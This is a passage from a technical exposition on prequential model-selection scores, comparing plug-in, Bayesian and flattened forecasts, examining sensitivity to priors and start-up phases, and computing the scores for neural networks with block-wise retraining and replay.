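whatever c is. Summed over the sequence, this is exactly ½ ln n. The plug-in's excess of c/(2i) sums to about (c/2) ln n. If c is 5, then after 1,000 items that is about 17 nats, against 3.5.

The ratio can also be below 1, and then the plug-in does better than the Bayesian rule. In Grünwald and de Rooij's example, the model is Poisson and every count is 4, so the estimate is exactly 4 after the first count and the plug-in has no further regret. The ratio is 1 for coins and other categorical data, because the model contains every distribution of a single item.

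Dawid's slides include the result that, even if the data come from outside the model, the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches the parameter value that would have forecast best. The excess loss per item goes to zero, but the prequential score adds up all the excesses, and c still affects the sum.

### Poisson forecasts on overdispersed counts

The Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean. Real counts, such as a shop's daily complaints, often vary more than that, which statisticians call *overdispersion*. A geometric distribution with mean μ has a larger variance, μ(1 + μ).

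Suppose the counts are 3, 9, 0, 7, 1, 4, which have mean 4 and variance 10. We use the first count to start both models and score their forecasts of the other five. The plug-in forecasts use the average of the counts so far. The Bayesian forecasts start from Jeffreys' prior updated on the first count, and we compute them with de Rooij and Grünwald's closed forms. The last row is a modified plug-in, explained below.

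| Rule | Poisson (bits) | Geometric (bits) | Geometric's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 23.7 | 19.8 | 3.9 |
| Plug-in | 28.2 | 19.5 | 8.7 |
| Flattened plug-in | 24.6 | 19.2 | 5.4 |

The geometric model wins under every rule, but the plug-in more than doubles its lead in bits, raising the likelihood ratio from about 15 to 1 to more than 400 to 1. Most of the difference comes from the first two scored counts. After a 3, the Poisson plug-in forecast has a mean of exactly 3, and its log-loss on the 9 is 8.5 bits. The Bayesian Poisson forecast allows for the uncertainty about the mean after one count, and its log-loss is 5.7 bits.

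Here the distortion exaggerates a conclusion that was probably right, but it can also produce wrong ones. With a mean of 4, the Poisson variance is 4 and the geometric variance is 20. If the data are geometric, the Poisson plug-in has c = 5, and its excess loss over its best fixed parameter is about 2 ln n nats more than the geometric plug-in's. If the data are Poisson, the geometric plug-in has c = 1/5, and its excess loss is about 0.4 ln n nats less than the Poisson plug-in's. Plug-in scoring is therefore biased towards the geometric model in both cases. Bayesian scoring avoids this bias because both models have an excess loss of ½ ln n.

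De Rooij and Grünwald found this bias by simulation before they could explain it. They drew samples from Poisson and geometric distributions with the same mean and checked how often each criterion picked the wrong one. With 30 counts per sample, the plug-in was about seven times as likely to label a Poisson sample geometric as to label a geometric sample Poisson, and the imbalance grew with the sample size. When both kinds of sample were equally likely, it had the highest error rate of the criteria they tried. BIC had the opposite bias. Both models have one parameter, so BIC picks the better fit, and it labelled geometric samples Poisson about four times as often as the reverse when the mean was 4 and twenty times as often when it was 16. The Bayesian score with Jeffreys' prior was the most dependable.

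The result was unexpected because earlier papers, which studied data that came from the model, had found the plug-in's regret to be (k/2) ln n, the same as for the other codes.

De Rooij and Grünwald expect the plug-in to find the right model eventually, if it is among the candidates, because a wrong model's extra loss grows in proportion to n, while the plug-in's extra loss grows only as a multiple of ln n. For example, when the data are Poisson with mean 4, the geometric model loses about 0.41 nats more per count than the Poisson model on average.

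If neither model is right, the delay can be long. Suppose a shop has always averaged 4 complaints a day and the true mean has risen to 4.5. The counts are geometric, but the owner compares two Poisson models, one with its mean fixed at 4 and one that learns the mean. Knowing the new mean lowers the expected log-loss by 0.030 nats per day. Leaving out the constants, the learning model with Bayesian forecasts loses ½ ln n nats by having to estimate the mean, and it makes this up after about 70 days. With plug-in forecasts c is 5.5, so the loss is 5.5 times as large and making it up takes about 580 days.

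### Flattened estimates

A better estimator doesn't solve the problem. Grünwald and Kotłowski (2010), in *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates*, prove a lower bound on the regret of any rule that always forecasts with a member of the model. When the data come from another exponential family with the same X and a larger variance, the regret is at least about (c/2) ln n for almost every parameter value. The larger variance limits how quickly any estimator can learn the mean, while the log-loss from each error still depends on the model's smaller variance.

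Their repair is to step slightly outside the model. They multiply the plug-in forecast by a correction:

$$p'(x_{i+1})=p_{\hat\mu_i}(x_{i+1})\;\frac{1+\frac{1}{2i}\,\frac{(x_{i+1}-\hat\mu_i)^2}{V(\hat\mu_i)}}{1+\frac{1}{2i}},$$

where V is the variance of X in the model, so V(μ) = μ for the Poisson. The factor is above 1 for outcomes more than one standard deviation from the estimate and below 1 for closer ones. The new forecast is therefore a little flatter, and the denominator makes its probabilities add up to 1.

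The denominators add about ½ ln n nats to the score, and the numerators subtract about (c/2) ln n on average. The subtraction cancels the (c/2) ln n from the ordinary plug-in, leaving about ½ ln n. The flattened forecast needs no integral, so it takes about as much computation as the ordinary plug-in.

In the table of six counts, flattening removes 3.6 of the 4.5 bits by which the Poisson plug-in score exceeds the Bayesian score. The geometric model's lead is still 5.4 bits rather than 3.9, because the theorem only guarantees that the remaining difference doesn't grow.

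Grünwald and Kotłowski proved this for one parameter. *Following the Flattened Leader* (Kotłowski, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2010) extends flattening to several parameters and reports a major improvement in model selection in simulations. With k parameters, the regret of the extended version is at most (k/2) ln n plus a constant for every sequence of bounded outcomes.

### The order of the data again

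If a model treats the items as independent, its Bayesian and NML scores don't depend on the order of the data, but its plug-in score generally does. With the six counts in the order 3, 9, 0, 7, 1, 4, the Poisson plug-in scores 28.2 bits. Swapping the 9 and the 0 raises this to 30.7 bits, because a Poisson distribution with mean 1.5 gives a 9 very low probability. The order 3, 4, 7, 9, 1, 0 gives 25.2 bits. The Bayesian score is 23.7 bits for all three orders.

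The plug-in score's dependence on order is acceptable if the data arrived in a real order, since a forecaster would have had to forecast them in that order. For unordered data, the choice of order is arbitrary. Grünwald and de Rooij cite Rissanen's suggestion to use the order that gives the lowest total. This gives a definite score, but it requires trying many orders, and the plug-in's regret can still differ from that of the other codes. For example, if every count is 4, all orders are the same, and the plug-in has almost no regret while the Bayesian score's regret grows as ½ ln n.

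An option that takes less computation is to shuffle the data several times, score every model on the same shuffles, and report the average and the spread. If the spread is larger than the gap between two models, the gap depends on the arbitrary order of the data. Averaging removes that dependence but not the variance-ratio bias, because the theorem already describes the average over random data.

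## Choosing the prior and the point at which scoring starts

A Bayesian model's prequential score depends on its prior, mostly through the first few forecasts, which are based on little data. The table gives scores in bits for a coin of unknown bias under four symmetric priors, on the usual ten tosses and on ten straight heads.

| Pseudo-count per side | HHTHHTHHTH | HHHHHHHHHH |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.65 | 1.04 |
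| 0.5 | 10.84 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 10.37 | 3.46 |
| 10 | 9.90 | 7.76 |
| Fair coin | 10.00 | 10.00 |

A pseudo-count of 0.01 expresses a strong belief, though it looks like almost no prior information. It puts about 95% of the prior probability on coins that land the same way at least 99% of the time. After two heads it gives tails a probability of 0.5%, so the tail on the third toss adds 7.7 bits to the loss, about half the total. The same prior does very well on ten straight heads.

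Large pseudo-counts express the opposite belief, that the coin is nearly fair, and as they grow the score approaches the fair coin's 10 bits. On the mixed sequence, the flexible model scores better than the fair coin only when the symmetric prior has more than about 2.5 pseudo-counts per side. The best symmetric prior has about 7.5 per side, and it improves on the fair coin by only 0.10 bits.

### The usual pseudo-counts

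Two common choices are the uniform prior, which has a pseudo-count of 1 per category, and Jeffreys' prior, which has a pseudo-count of 1/2 per category. The forecasting rule for Jeffreys' prior is also called the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator, after the two researchers who analysed it for data compression in 1981.

The argument for one half is that it limits the worst-case regret. For 1,000 coin tosses, the uniform prior has a regret of 4.66 bits if half the tosses are heads and 9.97 bits if all of them are. With Jeffreys' prior, the figures are 5.31 and 5.81 bits. Jeffreys' prior has slightly higher regret on balanced sequences but avoids the large regret on lopsided ones. Kontkanen and colleagues cite this kind of worst-case result as a strong theoretical justification for using Jeffreys' prior when there is no prior knowledge to express.

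In Bayesian networks, a third convention fixes the total and not the amount per cell, where a cell is one value of a variable combined with one combination of its parents' values. If a variable has r values and its parents have q combinations, each cell gets

$$\frac{\alpha}{r\,q} ,$$

where α is the *equivalent sample size*, the number of imaginary cases behind the prior. This is the BDeu score (Bayesian Dirichlet equivalent uniform). With a pseudo-count of 1 per cell, every added parent increases the number of imaginary cases. BDeu keeps it at α.

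Dividing α pseudo-counts evenly among each variable's cells removes the 0.04-bit difference between the chain and its reversal on Cooper and Herskovits's ten cases. With α = 4, the first variable in the chain gets 2 pseudo-counts per value and each later variable gets 1 per cell. Both chains then have a marginal likelihood of exactly 1/324,324,000, which is a log-loss of 28.27 bits.

### Many categories and few data

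Choosing 1 or one half changes the total score by a fraction of a bit on the usual tosses with two categories, but it can change the score by thousands of bits when there are many categories. In *A Layered Simplex Architecture for Large Alphabets*, Feder, Fogel and colleagues (2026) scored the words of the King James Bible, ignoring context, with a vocabulary of 100,000 possible words. The table gives the regret in bits per word.

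| Words read | Different words so far | Add 1 | Add ½ | Average over many pseudo-counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,160 | 4.60 | 3.85 | 1.08 |
| 100,000 | 3,839 | 1.91 | 1.36 | 0.32 |
| 915,860 | 13,550 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Adding 1 to every category adds 100,000 imaginary words to 10,000 real ones. The forecast for the next word then gives 90% of its probability to words that have not yet appeared, but only about 5% of the next 20,000 words were new. Adding one half is better but still far off. The last column averages over a range of pseudo-counts, and the data shift the weight toward the small ones. A more elaborate prior from Feder and colleagues, which mixes even and highly concentrated distributions, did slightly better still.

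A larger pseudo-count sometimes gives a lower loss. When Feder and colleagues drew 1,000 items from 10,000 equally likely categories, the expected excess loss on the next item was 0.04 bits with a pseudo-count of 1 and 0.11 bits with a pseudo-count of one half. The right pseudo-count depends on how concentrated the true distribution is, which the analyst usually doesn't know.

### How the chosen network changes with the total

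BDeu leaves one number to choose, α, and the best network can depend on it. In *On Sensitivity of the MAP Bayesian Network Structure*, Silander, Kontkanen and Myllymäki (2012) found the highest-scoring network for each of 20 public data sets by exact search, so the search added no errors. On a yeast data set with nine variables and 1,484 rows, they could get any number of arrows from 0 to the maximum of 36 by varying α, though some of that range needed absurd values, such as 10⁻²⁰.

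The best network also changed across ordinary values of α. Trying the whole numbers from 1 to 10, Silander and colleagues found more than one best network in 19 of the 20 data sets, and as many as eight in some. This happened even with a large sample. On census data with 32,561 rows, the best network had 28, 29, 31 and 33 arrows at α values of 2, 4, 8 and 16. In one breast cancer data set, moving α from 1.00 to 1.02 added an arrow. At 1.00, the penalty for the arrow's extra parameters was 32.04 nats and the gain in fit was 31.95. At 1.02, the penalty was 31.88 and the gain was 31.90.

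More imaginary data (a larger α) usually gave more arrows, which is surprising if one thinks of α as the strength of smoothing. This happens because an extra parent divides α among more cells, and the penalty for dividing it is smaller when each cell still has a reasonable pseudo-count.

Very small total pseudo-counts can also produce too many arrows, for a different reason. Suppose ten different people made the ten tosses, and a network has an arrow from the person to the toss. Each person has only one toss, so the model gives it probability one half whatever the pseudo-count, and the ten tosses have a log-loss of 10 bits. Without the arrow, α = 0.02 puts 0.01 on each side, and the log-loss is 15.65 bits. The useless arrow therefore lowers the log-loss by 5.65 bits. With α = 2 it lowers the log-loss by 0.37 bits, and with α = 20 it raises it by 0.10 bits.

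Scutari (2017), in *Beyond Uniform Priors in Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, describes this as a general problem with sparse data, which leave many cells empty. These can make extra arrows seem to carry no penalty, each new arrow creates more empty cells, and the search overfits. BDeu also gives pseudo-counts to combinations of parents' values that never occur, which leaves fewer for those that do. Scutari's alternative, BDs, divides α only among the combinations in the data. In Scutari's simulations, BDs combined with a different prior over networks recovered the true arrows more accurately than the standard BDeu set-up.

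*A Theoretical Analysis of the BDeu Scores in Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2016) states that BDeu finds a correct structure as the sample grows, so these are finite-sample problems. They also matter less to someone who only wants forecasts, since Silander and colleagues concede that different networks may perform equally well on a given task.

### Lindley's paradox

A uniform prior over a probability is easy to write down because a probability lies between 0 and 1. But a mean or a regression slope can be any number, so a vague prior over it has to spread over some range, and the width of that range directly affects the score.

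Take n observations from a normal distribution with variance 1. One model fixes the mean at 0. The other gives the mean a normal prior centred at 0 with standard deviation τ. Let z be √n times the sample average, the usual test statistic. The flexible model's prequential score minus the fixed model's is

$$\frac12\ln(1+n\tau^2)-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{n\tau^2}{1+n\tau^2}\ \text{nats}.$$

The first term grows without limit as the sample size or the width of the prior increases. The second term is the gain in fit, which can't exceed z²/2.

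In 1957 the statistician Dennis Lindley pointed out that, with a large enough sample, the Bayes factor can favour a mean of 0 even when a conventional test rejects it. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) gives an example with z = 1.96, where a conventional test rejects a mean of 0 at the 5% level. With 16,818 observations and τ = 1, the Bayes factor is 19 to 1 in favour of a mean of 0, which is a 95% probability if the two models started out equally likely. Robert doesn't find this very troubling. If the mean is not 0, z should grow like √n rather than stay at 1.96, and the Bayes factor eventually favours the right model.

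Robert is more concerned with the other way to make the first term large, which is widening the prior while the data stay fixed. The formula contains n and τ only as the product nτ², so at a given z, a prior 100 times wider has the same effect as 10,000 times as many observations. With 50 observations and z = 2, going from τ = 1 to τ = 100 changes the estimated mean from 0.277 to 0.283. This leaves the forecast for observation 51 almost unchanged but raises the score by 6.6 bits.

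If the first observation is close to 0, about 6 of the 6.6 bits come from the first forecast. Before any data, the model with τ = 100 forecasts that observation with a standard deviation of about 100, so it gives a low density to any value near 0. After one observation the model has a rough estimate of the mean, and its forecasts are nearly as good as the other model's.

Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, calculates the prior width τ at which the preferred model changes. With 50 observations and z = 2, that width is 0.99. The Bayes factor in favor of a mean of 0 is 0.83 at τ = 0.8 and 1.47 at τ = 1.5. Lovric concludes that Bayes factors are less suitable as default measures of evidence than their advocates say.

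The two analysts in the example disagree about the sign, but one has 0.3 bits of evidence and the other 0.6, so neither should claim much. With z = 3 and the same 50 observations, the sign changes only at τ = 12.7, which few people would choose if they expected a mean of around 1. Large samples are more worrying. For 5,000 observations and z = 1.96, Lovric's Bayes factors run from 0.62 at τ = 0.05 to 20.7 at τ = 2, a range of 5 bits.

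Robert argues that the score is right to penalize a very wide prior, because someone who has no idea where the mean might be if it isn't 0 has given no reason to prefer the alternative. This is convincing if the prior states what the analyst believed. But the prior is often a software default, or a large number chosen to have no influence on the estimates, and then the early losses reflect that choice rather than the analyst's beliefs.

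A flat prior over all numbers is worse still. It is *improper*, meaning that it doesn't integrate to 1, so one can multiply it by any constant without changing the posterior. This multiplies the marginal likelihood by the same constant, so a comparison can be made to favor either model. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, propose replacing log-loss with a score that uses only the slope and curvature of the log density, which the constant doesn't affect. The total is then no longer minus the log marginal likelihood or the length of a code. They also think that people worry too much about proper priors, since for models with different numbers of parameters the effect of the prior stays bounded while the main term grows with log n. That is right for large n, but at n = 100 the main term for one extra parameter is only about 1.3 bits.

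### A straight line that loses to a constant

Fong and Holmes show the same effect in a regression. They simulated 100 points from a straight line with intercept 1, slope 0.5 and noise of variance 1, and compared a constant, a straight line and a parabola. The intercept had the same wide prior throughout. The slope and the curvature had normal priors centred at 0, with variance 0.1, 1 or 10,000. The table gives scores in nats, so lower is better. (Fong and Holmes print log marginal likelihoods, which have the opposite sign: −158.82, −160.81 and −166.93 for the widest prior.)

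| Prior variance | Scored points | Constant | Straight line | Parabola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | all 100 | 158.82 | 155.57 | 156.12 |
| 1 | all 100 | 158.82 | 156.26 | 157.80 |
| 10,000 | all 100 | 158.82 | 160.81 | 166.93 |
| 0.1 | 90, after 10 for start-up | 153.80 | 150.39 | 150.94 |
| 1 | 90, after 10 for start-up | 153.80 | 150.77 | 151.90 |
| 10,000 | 90, after 10 for start-up | 153.80 | 150.91 | 152.30 |

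With the widest prior, the constant model scores 2 nats better than the true model. This is because raising the prior variance from 1 to 10,000 multiplies the standard deviation by 100, which should add ln 100 = 4.6 nats to the log-loss for each coefficient. The log-loss rises by 4.55 nats for the straight line, which has one such coefficient, and by 9.13 nats for the parabola, which has two.

The lower half of the table shows scores with a *start-up phase*, in which the models learn from 10 points before scoring begins. Fong and Holmes averaged over a million random choices of the 10 points in each run and rescaled the totals to 100 points. The straight line now has the best score under all three priors, and its score varies by only half a nat across them.

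### How long the start-up phase should be

The start-up phase also works for the coin. If scoring starts after HHT, the pseudo-counts 0.01, 0.5, 1 and 10 give 6.97, 6.84, 6.78 and 6.83 bits on the remaining seven tosses, so the spread shrinks from 5.7 bits to 0.2. The fair coin scores 7 bits on the same tosses, slightly worse than the flexible model under every prior. Starting after HH would not have helped, because the large loss comes from forecasting the first tail. The start-up phase has to be long enough for each model to see the kinds of outcome it needs to learn about.

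The part of the score that comes after the start-up phase is often called the conditional marginal likelihood, and some people use it to judge how well a model will generalise.

A start-up phase weakens the penalty for useless parameters. If scoring starts after m items, a useless parameter adds about ½ ln(n/m) nats to the summed log-loss, instead of about ½ ln n. If m is always 10% of the data, the penalty stays at about 1.15 nats however large n becomes, so, as with leave-one-out, the chance of picking a model with one useless parameter never goes to zero. If m is fixed at, say, 20 items, the penalty keeps growing with n.

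Fong and Holmes suggest starting to score after 10% of the data, after 50%, or after the smaller of 10% of the data and ten items per parameter. The last option is the best default for finding the true model, because the start-up phase stops growing once n is large. In their regression, longer start-up phases make it harder to tell the models apart. With the widest prior, the straight line scores 1.39 nats better than the parabola after 10 start-up points, 0.40 after 50 and 0.18 after 90, with all scores rescaled to 100 points.

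If the data have a natural order, the start-up phase is the beginning of the sequence. Otherwise the result depends on which items are in the start-up phase, so one should average it over random choices of those items, which can mean refitting the model many times.

### Intrinsic Bayes factors

The *intrinsic Bayes factor* applies the same idea to improper priors and makes the start-up phase as short as possible. Berger and Pericchi (2004), in *Training samples in objective Bayesian model selection*, define a minimal training sample as a subset of the data just large enough to turn every model's improper prior into a proper posterior. For a normal mean, one observation is enough. With m₀ and m₁ for the two models' marginal likelihoods under the improper priors, the intrinsic Bayes factor for model 1 is

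$$B_{10}=\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\times\text{average over training samples }s\text{ of }\frac{m_0(s)}{m_1(s)} .$$

The arbitrary constants appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel. The average can be arithmetic, geometric or a median. Fong and Holmes note that the geometric version has the same form as their averaged start-up score.

There can be a great many training samples, but Berger and Pericchi say that it is often enough to use about mn of them, where m is the size of each sample and n is the number of observations. They compared remission times for 42 leukaemia patients, some of whom took a drug. With 42, 84 and 210 random training samples, the Bayes factors in favour of a difference between the groups were 544, 493 and 584, or 8.9 to 9.2 bits.

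The intrinsic Bayes factor depends on the choice of training sample, as *A universal robust bound for the intrinsic Bayes factor* (2024) points out, and averaging over samples leaves the choice of average. *Bayesian model selection* (2021) therefore goes too far in describing the method as free of anything arbitrary or subjective. Using the method also amounts to choosing a prior. For 50 normal observations with z = 2, the arithmetic version should give a Bayes factor of about 1.4 to 1 in favor of a mean of 0, the same as a normal prior with variance 2. Berger and Pericchi recommend finding this implied prior and checking whether it is sensible. *Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors and Least Favorable Intrinsic Priors* (2026) computes lower bounds on the Bayes factor, which avoids relying on one average.

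Berger and Pericchi give two cases where minimal training samples fail. In one, the first model gives an event probability zero, the second gives it an unknown probability with pseudo-counts of zero, and the event happens once in n trials. That occurrence refutes the first model. But the second model's posterior is improper without one success and one failure, so every minimal training sample must contain the occurrence, and it is never scored. The Bayes factor for the second model over the first is then 1/(n − 1), which favours the refuted model. Drawing observations at random until the posterior is proper raises it to about one half, which still favours the refuted model.

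The other case is a regression in which each observation carries less information than the one before. The arithmetic version can then pick the wrong model even with unlimited data. Weighting the training samples by their information fixes this. Berger and Pericchi found no single best way to choose training samples, and they say users will need to use judgement.

### Averaging over priors, or fitting one

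A different remedy keeps every item in the score and puts a prior on the prior's settings, which statisticians call a *hierarchical* prior. Averaging the marginal likelihoods of K settings with equal weights gives a score at most log₂ K bits worse than the best setting's, because the average is at least 1/K times its largest term. For the four pseudo-counts in the coin table, the limit is 2 bits. The average scores 10.72 bits on the mixed sequence and 2.40 on ten straight heads, compared with 9.90 and 1.04 for the best of the four on each. The limit doesn't grow with the data, so the extra loss is negligible in a long sequence. In the first 10,000 words of the Bible, averaging over pseudo-counts saved about 35,000 bits compared with using a pseudo-count of 1.

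Fitting the prior's settings is quicker than averaging over them. One computes the score at many settings and keeps the best. But the chosen setting depends on all the data, including the items it helps to forecast, so the result is no longer a prequential score, and it favors models with more settings to tune. With only one number to fit, the harm is usually small. Silander and colleagues tried both methods on α, averaging uniformly over values from 1 to 100, and the two methods selected the same network for each of the 20 data sets. The fitted values ranged from 2 to 51. For choosing a value without fitting, they suggest the average number of values per variable. They found the common choice of α = 1 slightly too small.

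### Using earlier data at a discount

Sometimes an earlier study is the natural basis for a prior, but using it at full weight is risky if the new data come from a somewhat different source. The *power prior* raises the earlier study's likelihood to a power a₀ between 0 and 1. For counts, this means multiplying the old counts by a₀ and adding them to the pseudo-counts.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, finds the power that minimises the expected prequential score. Let the earlier study have N₀ items, let the model have k parameters, and let D be the expected log-loss per item, in nats, of using the new distribution to forecast the old data, beyond the loss of the old distribution itself. The part of the expected score that depends on a₀ is

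$$-\frac{k}{2}\ln a_0+a_0\left(N_0D+\frac{k}{2}\right).$$

The first term falls as the old data make the prior narrower. The second rises because the prior is centred in the wrong place. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$a_0=\frac{k}{2N_0D+k} .$$

The old study is then worth a₀N₀ items, which can never exceed k/(2D), however large the study was.

If an old coin landed heads in 30% of 1,000 tosses and the new coin is fair, then D = 0.0823 and a₀ = 0.006, so the 1,000 tosses count as six. Reznik's exact calculation for 4,096 new tosses gives an expected excess loss of 3.2 nats at the best discount and 67.4 at full weight. Ignoring the old tosses and using Jeffreys' prior gives about 3.9 nats. Compared with ignoring the old tosses, the best discount therefore reduces the loss by less than 1 nat, while full weight increases it by about 64.

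Getting a₀ wrong by a factor of two raises the log-loss by only about 0.15 nats per parameter, so a rough guess at D is enough. The user has to supply that guess, because the formula doesn't estimate D. The derivation concerns one model's forecasts, but in a comparison each model has its own k and D, and so its own best discount.

### A sensitivity check

The following procedure takes little more work than computing the score once, except for the search over networks.

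1. Before scoring, write down the prior for each model, and the narrowest and widest versions that seem defensible. For continuous parameters, simulate a few data sets from each prior. A slope with a standard deviation of 100 is easy to type, but the simulated data will look absurd.
2. Score every model at the chosen prior, at both extremes and at a few points between. Take the difference for each pairing of settings, since the models' priors need not move together. For counts, the code given earlier does this by changing its last argument.
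3. Find the setting at which the preferred model changes, and judge whether it lies inside the defensible range. For a normal mean, set the formula for Lindley's paradox to zero and solve for τ.
4. Look at the running totals. If most of the difference comes from the first few items, score again after a start-up phase of ten items per parameter or 10% of the data, whichever is less. Lengthen it if the models still haven't seen the outcomes they need, and skip the same items for every model.
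5. When searching for a Bayesian network, repeat the search with several values of α, such as 1, the average number of values per variable, and 10. Keep a list of the arrows that appear every time.
6. Report the range of differences, the setting where the preference changes, and the scores with and without the start-up phase.

For the ten tosses, with pseudo-counts from 0.5 to 10 per side, the flexible model scores between 0.84 bits worse and 0.10 bits better than the fair coin, and the preference changes at about 2.5. If scoring starts after the first three tosses, the flexible model is ahead by about 0.2 bits at the settings tried. All these differences are below 1 bit, which is a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1, so ten tosses are too few to choose between the models.

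## Computing the score for neural networks and language models

Unlike counts with a Dirichlet prior, neural networks have no closed-form marginal likelihood, because nobody can average exactly over a prior on millions of weights. Researchers therefore mostly use plug-in forecasts from a network trained on the data so far. Like other plug-in forecasts, these are sensitive to wrong models and to the order of the data, and they need a lot of computation.

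Most published scores are for image labels. The network receives each image and gives a probability to every possible label, and the score counts only the labels. Two standard data sets are MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Giving each class a probability of one tenth loses 3.32 bits per label, or 199,000 bits for MNIST and 166,000 for CIFAR-10. Running the prequential loop exactly on MNIST would mean training 60,000 networks on ever longer sequences, about as much work as 30,000 ordinary training runs.

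### Retraining at a few points

The usual shortcut is to retrain only now and then, and to score the data in blocks:

1. Give the first few items, say eight, equal probabilities for every label, and add up their log-losses.
2. Train a new network, from random starting weights, on those items.
3. Freeze the network and add its log-losses on the next block, which is typically as long as all the data before it.
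4. Train another new network on everything scored so far, and use it for the block after that.
5. Repeat until the data run out.

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) retrained their networks on the first 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 32,768 MNIST images. These 13 training sets contain 65,528 images in total, so the calculation takes about as much work as training once on the full data set.

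The block-wise total is the exact score of a forecasting system that rarely updates. It usually overestimates the score from retraining after every item, because the network forecasts most items in a block without having trained on all the items before them. In the last MNIST block, a network trained on 32,768 images forecasts all of the remaining 27,232 labels.

The learning errors derived earlier indicate the size of this effect. If errors in k parameters give a forecast after i items an average excess loss of k/(2i) nats, the items from t to 2t should add (k/2) ln 2, or 0.35k nats. A network frozen at t has an excess loss of k/(2t) nats on each of those t items, or 0.5k nats in total, which is 44% more. If the excess loss falls only as 1/√i, the overstatement is 21%. Blocks that grow by a quarter instead of doubling reduce the 44% to 12%, but the combined length of the training sets then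 rises from about twice to about five times the length of the last one.

On a single short sequence, the error can go the other way. Laplace's rule scores 9.59 bits on HHTHHTHHTH if it updates only after tosses 1, 2, 4 and 8, and 10.37 bits if it updates after every toss, because the out-of-date forecasts happened to fit the tosses that followed better.

### Training continuously, with replay

The alternative is to keep one network and go on training it as the data arrive. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, use a loop that takes the data in small batches, for example 32 images at a time:

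1. Forecast the labels of the new batch and add the log-losses to the total.
2. Adjust the weights on the new batch.
3. Adjust them further on earlier images, typically 25 to 100 of them for each new one.
4. Move on to the next batch.

Step 3, called *replay*, lets the network learn from each image many times, as in ordinary training. Drawing earlier images at random is slow when the data don't fit in memory, so Bornschein and colleagues use a set of pointers that each read the data in the original order. At step t, each pointer jumps back to the first image with probability 1/t and otherwise moves forward by one. This keeps each pointer equally likely to be at any image seen so far. Storing only part of the earlier data made the scores considerably worse.

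With replay, no forecast is far out of date, but a different error appears. A network that trains on part of a data set and then on all of it often generalises worse than one that trains on all of it from the start, even when all the data come from the same source. Later forecasts can therefore be worse than those of a freshly trained network, which also makes the total too high.

Bornschein and colleagues ran each method with 250 random settings (100 on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs). For a given amount of computing, replay usually gave the lowest score. The exception was CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, where block-wise scoring with fresh networks gave the lowest score at the largest amounts of computing. Since both errors usually raise the total, the lower of the two totals is normally closer to the score from retraining before every item. Keeping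 the best of 250 runs uses the data to choose the settings, but naming one run out of 250 takes only 8 bits, which is negligible next to totals in the thousands.

If the source changes over time, replay should favour recent items. Bornschein and colleagues computed the score on 37 million dated photographs, each labelled with the place where it was taken, and got much better results by replaying recent photographs more often. On data from a fixed source, nearly uniform replay worked best.

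### Calibrating the forecasts

Networks trained on little data tend to be overconfident, which greatly increases their log-loss. Suppose a network picks the right class out of ten 90% of the time. If it gives its choice a probability of 90% and splits the rest evenly among the other classes, its average loss is 0.79 bits. If it gives its choice 99.9% instead, its average loss is 1.31 bits, although its choices are the same.

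A classification network computes a raw value for each class and then converts these values to probabilities. The usual fix for overconfident probabilities is to multiply all the raw values by the same positive factor, which makes the forecast sharper or flatter without changing which class is most probable. The factor has to be fitted on data that the weights haven't trained on, or it will reflect the network's overconfident fit to its training data.

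In their block-wise runs, Bornschein and colleagues train the weights on 90% of the data so far and use the other 10% to set the factor. With replay, they don't need to set any data aside. They score each new batch, use it to adjust the factor by one small step, and only then train the weights on it. This method, which they call *forward-calibration*, lowered the score by 1.9% to 2.6% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Rescaling the weights inside the network's layers had a larger effect where they tried it, lowering the score by 18% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on CIFAR-100.

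### The scores for image labels

The table gives the scores from 2018 and 2022 in thousands of bits. Bornschein and colleagues report nats, so their figures must be multiplied by 1.44 to be comparable with Blier and Ollivier's.

| Forecasts | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 199 | 166 |
| Variational approximation (2018) | 22–24 | 89.0 |
| Blocks (2018) | 4.10 | 45.3 |
| Blocks, choosing among networks (2018) | 4.05 | 34.6 |
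| Replay (2022) | 3.0 | 31.9 |

The *variational* method replaces the posterior over the weights with a simpler distribution, here an independent normal distribution for each weight. This gives an upper bound on the negative log marginal likelihood, which training minimises directly. Blier and Ollivier were surprised that the method did so much worse than ordinary training scored in blocks. They couldn't tell whether the approximation was poor or whether the exact Bayesian score would also have been high.

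It was also surprising at the time that networks with so many weights could score well. Sending a million weights at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, and BIC would penalise a million parameters by about 7.9 million bits on 60,000 items. The best network in 2018 needed 4,100 bits for all the MNIST labels and classified 99.5% of the test images correctly, so the number of weights is a very poor measure of how fast a network learns.

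On CIFAR-10 the block-wise total has the same catch-up problem that van Erven and colleagues found in text. The best network forecast better than equal probabilities after about 1,000 images, but its total log-loss stayed higher until about 5,000. Blier and Ollivier therefore allowed a different forecaster in each block, choosing among equal probabilities, a small network and a large network trained in two ways. Encoding the choice among these four options takes 2 bits per block, or fewer than 30 bits in total, and switching lowered the score by 10,700 bits. Replay's score is 30% lower than the plain block-wise score but only 8% lower than the score with switching.

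Blier and Ollivier also switched between copies of the same network that had trained for different numbers of passes through the data. This lowered the score from 45,300 to 34,900 bits without changing the architecture. The score therefore depends on the whole training procedure, including the starting weights, the method of adjusting them, any random alterations to the images and the rule for when to stop. Comparing two architectures is fair only if both have had similar tuning, and a report should state the whole procedure along with the block boundaries and the order of the data.

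### Two things held-out data can miss

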